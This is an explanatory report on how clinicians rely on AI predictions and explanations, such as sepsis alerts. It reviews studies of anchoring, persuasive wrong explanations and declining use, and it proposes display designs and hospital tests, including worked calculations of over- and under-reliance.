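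Annotations on a scan are easier to check than the reasons for a sepsis forecast, so the results from imaging may not apply to sepsis alerts.

### Why wrong advice is persuasive

People may treat an explanation as further evidence for a prediction, even though it only restates the grounds for it. In one case from Xu and colleagues' study, the AI misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The language model then explained that the two halves of the mole did not match, a recognised warning sign. The description was plausible, but the language model had produced reasons to support a diagnosis it had already received. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they know, whereas for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence.

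Fluent explanations also influence doctors. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked three experienced doctors to judge diagnoses based on patients' complaints. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading a language model's explanations, although they also found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs.

Showing similar past patients can have the same effect. The doctor on the surgical ward may count three past patients with sepsis as three more pieces of evidence, even if the software chose them because their outcome matched the prediction.

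**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who would have estimated the woman's risk at 20% may start from 60% after seeing the score, and adjust too little. In interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, some physicians took the system's recommendation as their starting point, while many preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it.

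**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic conditions from facial photographs, clinicians found AI support especially useful when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall performance. If clinicians value an explanation only when they already agree with it, it is unlikely to correct a mistake they share with the AI.

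Lack of time makes over-reliance worse, because checking takes longer than agreeing. The annotations in Gaube and colleagues' study did not make reading faster. Even clinicians who notice that something is wrong may not turn to the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive care physicians examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for simulated sepsis patients. They looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

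### Why experience may not correct the mistake

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover a bad AI system by watching what happened to their patients. The experiment used a fictitious disease and drug. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups.

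In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct answer was 50 for both. They rated the AI's classification as fairly reliable, at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who thought it more reliable were no more likely to follow it.

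In the second experiment, with another 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still judged its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. The table shows what a typical physician would have seen, calculated from the average treatment rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
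|---|---|---|
| Treated | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Recovered after treatment | 16 | 8 |
| Not treated | 7 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Recovered without treatment | 5 | 13 |

The AI's label led the physician to treat more patients in the first group than in the second. If she remembered only the recoveries after treatment, she would recall twice as many in the first group, which would seem to confirm the label. To find the mistake, she would have to compare recovery rates, which are about 70% in both groups, with or without treatment.

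The experiment was artificial. The physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so deferring to it was partly reasonable. Vinas and colleagues accept this, but argue that the physicians' judgements of the drug should still have followed the recovery rates they saw. The physicians also saw no explanations of the AI's predictions, so the results cannot show whether an explanation would have helped.

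A doctor who gives antibiotics to patients flagged by a sepsis alert will see most of them stay well, including many who never had an infection, and may credit the alert. Hospitals should therefore calculate the alert's results across all patients and show them as rates, so that staff do not have to judge the alert from the cases they remember.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

To counter anchoring, the software can prompt clinicians to record their own assessment before it shows a prediction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea outside medicine, on about 200 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. In one design, people had to decide before seeing the advice, and in two others they had to wait for it or click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and its explanation immediately.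 But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Xu and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They assigned some participants to judge each image before seeing the AI's answer and others to see the answer first. Both groups then judged the image again with the same information. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, either for the public or for physicians. Seeing the AI's answer first seemed to increase deference, particularly among physicians who read the language model's explanations, for whom the deferential share rose by 19 points. The public's average rise of 8 points was not significant.

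Committing to an answer can also make people too reluctant to change it. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which over 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings and other material before seeing the AI's opinion. The AI raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and they rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Everyone judged first, so the simulations don't show whether judging first caused the under-reliance.

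The extra step takes time. If entering an estimate took 20 seconds, doing so twice a day for 30 patients would take a ward's staff 20 minutes a day. Asking only when the software is about to raise an alert would save time, but staff would soon learn that the request appears only for high-risk patients, so it would reveal the prediction. The software could hide this by also asking about a few patients at random. For urgent alerts, even a short delay may be unacceptable, so the designer might reserve this step for slower decisions, such as whether to stop antibiotics.

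*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospital can then see how often the AI turned a correct decision into a wrong one and how often it helped.

### Showing evidence against the prediction

When a display shows only supporting evidence, clinicians have to think of objections themselves. In Xu and colleagues' study, the similar images all had the predicted label. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 17.0 points with these images, compared with 14.6 points with the prediction alone. Solomon and colleagues' confirmed X-rays also all supported the AI's diagnosis, and they did not help physicians when that diagnosis was wrong.

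There is some evidence for showing neighbours from more than one class. Doing so reduced over-reliance in the *PCNN* experiment with image classification, and physicians in Suresh and colleagues' study used neighbours with different labels to question the model's reading of a heartbeat. Neither study used patient records, so we do not know whether showing contrasting patients would reduce doctors' over-reliance on wrong sepsis predictions.

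Contrary evidence will also appear beside correct predictions and may lead clinicians to reject them. Suppose the true risk for patients like the woman on the surgical ward is 60%. The chance that all ten of her nearest neighbours had sepsis would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A doctor who treated any exception as a sign of error would doubt almost every such prediction. The display can make this less likely by stating how many exceptions are normal, for example, "Among past patients with a score of 60%, about four in ten neighbours did not develop sepsis."

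Contrasting cases also take longer to read than a single score. A doctor on a ward round can probably use at most four cases, two with sepsis and two without, in a table that marks the differences. For slower diagnostic work, Zewe describes an approach in which the clinician gives a diagnosis first and the AI then challenges it by pointing out other conditions to consider.

### Giving explanations on request

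If explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, the designer can hide them until the clinician asks. This saves time in routine cases and may reduce accuracy only slightly, since physicians in Xu and colleagues' study gained at least as much from the prediction alone as from written explanations.

In other studies, clinicians without explanations rejected good advice. In Panigutti and colleagues' experiment, the typical participant did not move at all towards correct advice given without an explanation, and practitioners in Naiseh's prescription study rejected about 40% of the correct recommendations. Hiding the explanation may therefore reduce over-reliance somewhat but increase under-reliance. This does more harm than good if the software is usually right and clinicians tend to doubt it.

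Explanations on request also do little about mistakes that the clinician and the AI share. Xu and colleagues suggest showing a brief rationale in routine cases, and adding similar cases or conflicting findings when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would direct her attention to disagreements, but it would also do little when she and the AI make the same mistake. A designer could have explanations appear automatically under a few conditions that do not depend on her opinion, such as a missing lactate result or an unusually even split among the patient's neighbours.

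The form of the explanation matters as well as its timing. When physicians in *Nothing works without the doctor* could no longer follow the system's rationale, they often went back to their own assessment. That protects patients when the prediction is wrong, but an obscure explanation would be just as likely to make clinicians reject a correct prediction.

### Warning that no past patient is close

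When a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, the software can display a warning that it has no closely comparable cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that systems check the quality of each input and explicitly decline to answer when it falls outside what they support. In an experiment the review describes, 20 people each scanned the same five patients with an AI tool, and the tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning. Even an ordinary patient's scan can therefore be an input that the model handles badly. The review does not report a test of such warnings.

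Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of every 100 patients, and the software warns about the five whose neighbours are furthest away. If the model is wrong about two of those five, twice its usual rate, the warnings cover only two of the 20 errors.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No warning | 77 | 18 | 95 |

The warning appears for only two of the 20 wrong predictions. Clinicians who are reassured when no warning appears may become more likely to accept the other 18. The warning also appears beside three correct predictions, which clinicians may now reject. Lowering the threshold would flag more wrong predictions but also more correct ones, and staff who see warnings constantly tend to stop reading them.

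Whether the warning appears also depends on how distance is measured. If the embedding reflects which laboratory stained a tissue sample, as it did in most of the models de Jong and colleagues examined, the warning might appear for an ordinary case from a new hospital but not for a rare disease from a familiar one. Developers should therefore use past patients' cases to check that the model is less accurate when the warning appears.

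The warning takes little time to read if it is short and specific, for example, "Few past patients had both a lactate above 4 and an age over 90."

### Withholding the prediction

The most drastic option is to show no prediction when it is likely to mislead. This makes sense if clinicians do better alone than with the advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, predictions from the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and those from the biased models lowered it by 11.3. If a share *b* of predictions were as bad as the biased ones, the gains and losses would cancel out when

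2.9 × (1 − b) = 11.3 × b

which gives b = 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20%. With explanations, the same calculation gives 4.4 / 13.5, or about 33%. On these figures, a hospital that expected more than a fifth of the unexplained predictions for some group of patients to be this bad would do better to turn them off for that group. The estimate is rough, since clinicians might respond differently to a system that was biased less often.

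Withholding predictions eliminates over-reliance on them, but clinicians also lose the correct ones. In the table above, withholding the five predictions that carry warnings would remove two wrong predictions and three right ones. That could still be worthwhile if clinicians tend to follow bad advice about unusual patients and would have managed well without the good advice. If they are as inaccurate on their own as the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were, even a doubtful suggestion may be better than none. Clinicians also need more time without a prediction, because they have to assess the patient from the beginning.

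Withholding a prediction can also mislead clinicians. A doctor who sees no sepsis score may assume that the risk is low, when the software made no estimate. The screen should show the reason in place of the number, for example, "No sepsis estimate: too few similar patients in the data. Please assess as usual."

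## Testing whether the explanations work

A designer has to watch doctors make decisions to know whether they will take "No sepsis estimate" as reassurance and whether they will use the similar patients sensibly. Gambetti and colleagues recommend testing clinical systems on real tasks with clinicians rather than members of the public. Studies of reliance on AI rarely do this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI.

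### A test with past patients

A hospital can make its test realistic without risk to anyone by using the records of past patients. For the sepsis warning, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose 20 past ward patients who were not in the training data, and have specialists read their notes to settle who developed sepsis. Include 14 patients whom the model got right and six whom it got wrong, with both false alarms and missed cases.
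2. Recruit the doctors and nurses who would receive the warnings, including those who work nights.
3. Show them each record as it stood when the model made its prediction, and ask whether they would start treatment for sepsis.
4. Assign each clinician at random to see the prediction alone, the prediction with four similar patients, or the prediction with four irrelevant patients.
5. Keep the outcomes hidden until the end, so that clinicians do not learn during the test which predictions were wrong.

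The six wrong predictions should be mistakes that the model really made, since invented ones may be easier or harder to notice. Some will have a cause that a clinician could find, such as a fast heart rate from pain after surgery. Others will be due to chance, because a patient with a 60% risk often stays well. No explanation could help clinicians spot the second kind, so the hospital should report results for the two kinds separately.

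The group that sees the prediction alone is essential. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones without an explanation. A hospital that tested only the full display might conclude that the examples helped its staff tell right recommendations from wrong ones, when the staff could already do so. A fourth group with no AI, as in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), would also show whether the prediction itself helps.

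### Showing irrelevant examples on purpose

The software can produce irrelevant examples by showing each patient with the neighbours chosen for a different patient. The woman who had bowel surgery, for example, might appear beside four patients chosen for a 34-year-old man with asthma. The rest of the display must stay the same, including the mix of outcomes. If the relevant examples are two patients with sepsis and two without, the irrelevant ones must be too, or clinicians may respond to the number of sepsis cases rather than to the examples' relevance.

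*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and a faulty explanation. The researchers had shuffled the explanation so that each contribution was matched to the wrong feature, and experts checked that none of the results happened to make medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the shuffling. A hospital that runs a similar test should tell its staff about the deception afterwards.

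The table gives four results that the sepsis test might produce, with invented figures for the share of predictions that clinicians follow.

| Prediction alone | With similar patients | With irrelevant patients | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 81% | 81% | Any examples persuade them, relevant or not |
| 68% | 81% | 68% | They use relevant examples and disregard the others |
| 68% | 68% | 68% | They ignore the examples |
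| 68% | 81% | 55% | Irrelevant examples make them doubt the prediction |

In the first row, clinicians make the same decisions whether or not the examples are relevant to the patient. The behaviour in the last row may be a mistake if a separate search found the examples, even though it looks like good judgement. After each decision, researchers could ask clinicians which of the four example patients they would compare with their own, to check whether they noticed when the examples did not match.

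Swapping in an asthma patient's neighbours tests only whether clinicians use what they can see. To test whether a description of the training data helps, the hospital needs examples that look relevant but aren't, for a reason the examples don't show. For instance, the developers may have filled in missing lactate values, or the "sepsis" label may come from a rule that the specialists reject. Half the clinicians would also see the description. If it helps, they should rely less on these examples than the other half.

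Experiments with empty or wrong explanations suggest that the danger described in the first row is real, although none of the studies below tested clinicians. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with advice from a software agent. They were about as satisfied with explanations that contained nothing useful as with useful ones, but the useful ones led to significantly higher scores, a difference that a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* cites studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust.

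Bad explanations do not always mislead people, however. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, each with faithful explanations, nonsensical explanations or none. Neither kind of explanation raised the trust people reported in any of the classifiers. Nonsensical explanations lowered trust in the 76% classifier, but faithful ones did not. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, found that explanations raised trust in about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a random one. A hospital therefore can't predict how its own staff will react to explanations.

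Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran the closest equivalent of the irrelevant-example test, with two language models as judges. The models assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use, each shown with a written explanation of either that forecast or a different one. Using a mismatched explanation made no difference to accuracy, and both kinds raised the models' reported confidence. This result is a reason to run the test with doctors, who may not react as language models do.

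Anyone hoping to show that two displays have the same effect can use the statistical approach in the study by Lukassen and colleagues. Finding no difference is not enough, because a small test will often miss one. They treated differences in accuracy of up to about five percentage points in either direction as too small to matter. They then compared judges who had all the information, including the explanation, with judges who had only the basic data, and found only a 35% probability that the true difference was that small. The study therefore found no benefit from the additional information but could not rule one out.

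### How the share of wrong predictions changes the result

Suppose ten clinicians see the prediction alone and ten see it with examples of similar patients. Each clinician judges the same 20 patients, so each group makes 200 decisions. The AI is right in 140 of each group's decisions. Because the decision is yes or no, a clinician who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer.

| | Prediction alone | With similar patients |
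|---|---|---|
| Followed a right prediction | 112 of 140 (80%) | 126 of 140 (90%) |
| Followed a wrong prediction | 24 of 60 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Correct decisions | 112 + 36 = 148 (74%) | 126 + 24 = 150 (75%) |

The examples halve under-reliance, from 20% to 10%, but raise over-reliance from 40% to 60%. These effects nearly cancel out only because the AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and accuracy rises by one percentage point. A hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that the examples are harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

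The results would be quite different if the AI's accuracy changed, even if clinicians kept following right and wrong predictions at the same rates.

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions, prediction alone | Correct decisions, with similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 85% |
| 70% | 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |

For the first row, the calculation with similar patients is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. The examples help when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time and do harm below that. A developer could make the same display look good or bad by choosing how many wrong predictions to include in the test. Test reports should state separately how often clinicians followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones, so that each hospital can work out the result for its own patients.

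If the model is right 90% of the time, a 20-case test that matched its real accuracy would contain only two errors, too few to measure over-reliance. The designer has to include extra errors and correct for them afterwards, but people may behave differently when they see more mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes an experiment in which 20% of an image classifier's answers were wrong, although its real error rate was about 1%. Showing similar past cases made people judge the wrong answers less harshly, but did not change their trust in the system or their satisfaction with it. The researchers suspected that a 20% error rate was too high for any explanation to make up for.

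The order of the cases may also matter. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of medical diagnosis with conversational AI, cites evidence that trust falls quickly after an error and is hard to restore. A clinician who notices a mistake in the first case may doubt the next 19 predictions. The hospital should show each clinician the cases in a different random order. It could also give some clinicians fewer wrong predictions, to check whether they follow the AI at the same rates as the others.

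Twenty clinicians are too few for firm conclusions. If all the decisions were independent, the 20-point rise in over-reliance would be compatible with a true rise of 2 to 38 points. But each clinician judges six wrong predictions, and someone who follows one is more likely to follow another. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 60 decisions give about as much information as 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30 independent ones, and the range widens to anything from a 5-point fall to a 45-point rise.

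On the same assumptions, a test would need about 32 clinicians in each group, or 96 for the three displays, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point rise. A study of that size is feasible, at least for a group of hospitals. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that gave radiologists a language model's advice in different formats. It had 101 participants in three groups, who together made 2,020 assessments.

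A single hospital could run the test with fewer clinicians by having each of them use all three displays on different patients. But a clinician who notices that one set of examples is absurd may become suspicious of the relevant ones.

### What to measure

| Measure | What the hospital can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or satisfaction scale | Whether clinicians are willing to use the system | An empty explanation can score as well as a useful one |
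| Questions about the system | Whether clinicians know who is in the data and how the software chose the examples | Better understanding may not change decisions |
| Following rates for right and wrong predictions | How common under-reliance and over-reliance are | They include mistakes the clinician would have made anyway |
| Changes from a first answer | Whether the AI corrected the clinician or misled her | Asking for a first answer may change how she decides |
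| Confidence | Whether clinicians are surer when they are right | The average can rise for wrong decisions too |
| Time | Whether the display fits into the working day | A faster decision may mean less checking |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients benefit | They also depend on treatment and staffing, and need many patients |

Following rates are the most useful measure for a first test, but they do not show why a clinician agreed with a mistake. Suppose the clinicians in the example had recorded a first answer before seeing the AI's. Suppose also that, for the 60 wrong predictions, each group's first answers were right 40 times and matched the AI's mistake 20 times, and that nobody abandoned an answer that matched the AI's. The group that saw the prediction alone followed 24 wrong predictions, so its clinicians would have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one four times, keeping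 90% of their right answers. The group that also saw similar patients would have switched 16 times, keeping 60%.

Raees and Papangelis call this share relative self-reliance. Its counterpart, relative AI reliance, is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the AI's right answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. Few clinical systems do this, so a hospital whose software will show the prediction immediately should also test it with the prediction shown immediately. Their review lists three studies of example-based explanations, none of which found a clear effect on appropriate reliance.

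Ratings can rise without better decisions because clinicians usually know how often the system agreed with them but not which of their decisions were right. In the worked example, clinicians followed the AI in 136 of 200 decisions without examples (68%) and in 162 of 200 with them (81%). The system would seem more sensible to them, although they made only two more correct decisions. An explanation can also make the work feel easier by organising the patient's data, even when the prediction is wrong.

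Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) found this combination of better ratings and uncertain accuracy in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. They tested AICare with 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. The system predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of early birth in twin and other multiple pregnancies. Its screen shows how the risk has changed over time, which readings contributed most, how the patient's readings compare with other patients', and a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five past patients with AICare and five from ordinary records.

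| | Ordinary records | With AICare | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 | 0.018 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 | 0.023 |
| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 | 12 | 0.77 |
| Correct assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 | 0.62 |

The eight clinicians made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with AICare and 25 out of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was significant, but average confidence rose among junior clinicians across the study, so a hospital that judged AICare by clinicians' confidence could miss harm to those who most need help. Because the study compared AICare with no AI at all, it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions, which were correct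 for 80% of the cases used to measure accuracy.

### What researchers usually test

Gambetti and colleagues surveyed studies of 16 clinical systems with explanations. The main method was a questionnaire for six systems, thinking aloud for three, interviews for three, a focus group for one and a mixture of methods for three. Clinicians' opinions were mostly positive, but only two of the teams had asked clinicians for their views before building the system.

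Several of the studies show that users' approval may be weak evidence that an explanation works. In a test of explanations for sepsis predictions, 78% of physicians were satisfied, yet the researchers found the explanations inconsistent. Many clinicians who tried a system for predicting a dangerous heart rhythm said it could make them more confident, but did not change their decisions. Sleep technicians found another system's explanations convincing, although these did not show which predictions were doubtful.

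One of the 16 studies varied the quality of the AI. Radiologists used a good or a poor system, with or without explanations. They learned false lessons from the poor system, but fewer when its predictions came with explanations. A study that used only the good system could not have shown this benefit.

Studies of AI in healthcare seem to rarely test whether clinicians' trust is warranted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports, 17 observed behaviour, and six checked calibration, meaning whether trust matched the AI's performance (some used more than one method). About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, but that figure combines accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and user acceptance. Strong and colleagues recommend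 measuring stated trust, behaviour and calibration together.

Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patient outcomes in real care. One of them, on a sepsis system, tracked how often staff acted on an alert and the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were. A hospital testing a display of similar patients would need a very large trial to detect an effect on deaths, so it will usually have to judge the display by its effect on clinicians' decisions.

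### Testing in use

Clinicians who agree to look at a system in a test may stop opening it on a ward. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week trial of SHAKED, a clinical decision support system built on several language models, in an emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet the share of physicians using the system fell from 68% to 30%. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

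Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the system by 28%. If a doctor had a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the chance after six hours would be about 17%. Yesil blames fatigue, which fits the decline within a shift but does not explain why use also fell from week to week, since every shift starts afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which cases the system helped with. They were much more likely to open it for radiology consultations.

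SHAKED is a different kind of tool from a sepsis display, but people could also stop using a panel of similar patients if it takes a click to open. The software should record how often staff open the examples, when in the shift, and for which patients. A hospital could switch the examples on in some wards and off in others, chosen at random, and compare all the patients in the two groups. It should not compare patients whose doctors opened the panel with those whose doctors did not, because doctors may open it mainly for difficult cases.

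The people who use the system may also change. Zhu and colleagues found that senior clinicians checked individual points on the risk graph more than three times as often as junior ones, though the analysis included only three juniors. A display tested on consultants may therefore fail when newly qualified doctors use it. It may also fail after staff turnover, because new staff will have missed the introduction to the system and its weaknesses.

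The model can also become less accurate over time, which researchers call *drift*. Only six of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review proposed continuing checks for it. Drift can make a helpful explanation harmful even if clinicians behave as before. The hospital should track the model's accuracy on its own patients and reconsider the examples if accuracy falls close to the level at which they stop helping, which was two-thirds in the worked example.

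Nobody should show deliberately irrelevant examples to a doctor who is treating a real patient. The hospital can repeat that part of the test with current staff and records of recent past cases whenever the developers retrain the model or change how the software measures similarity.
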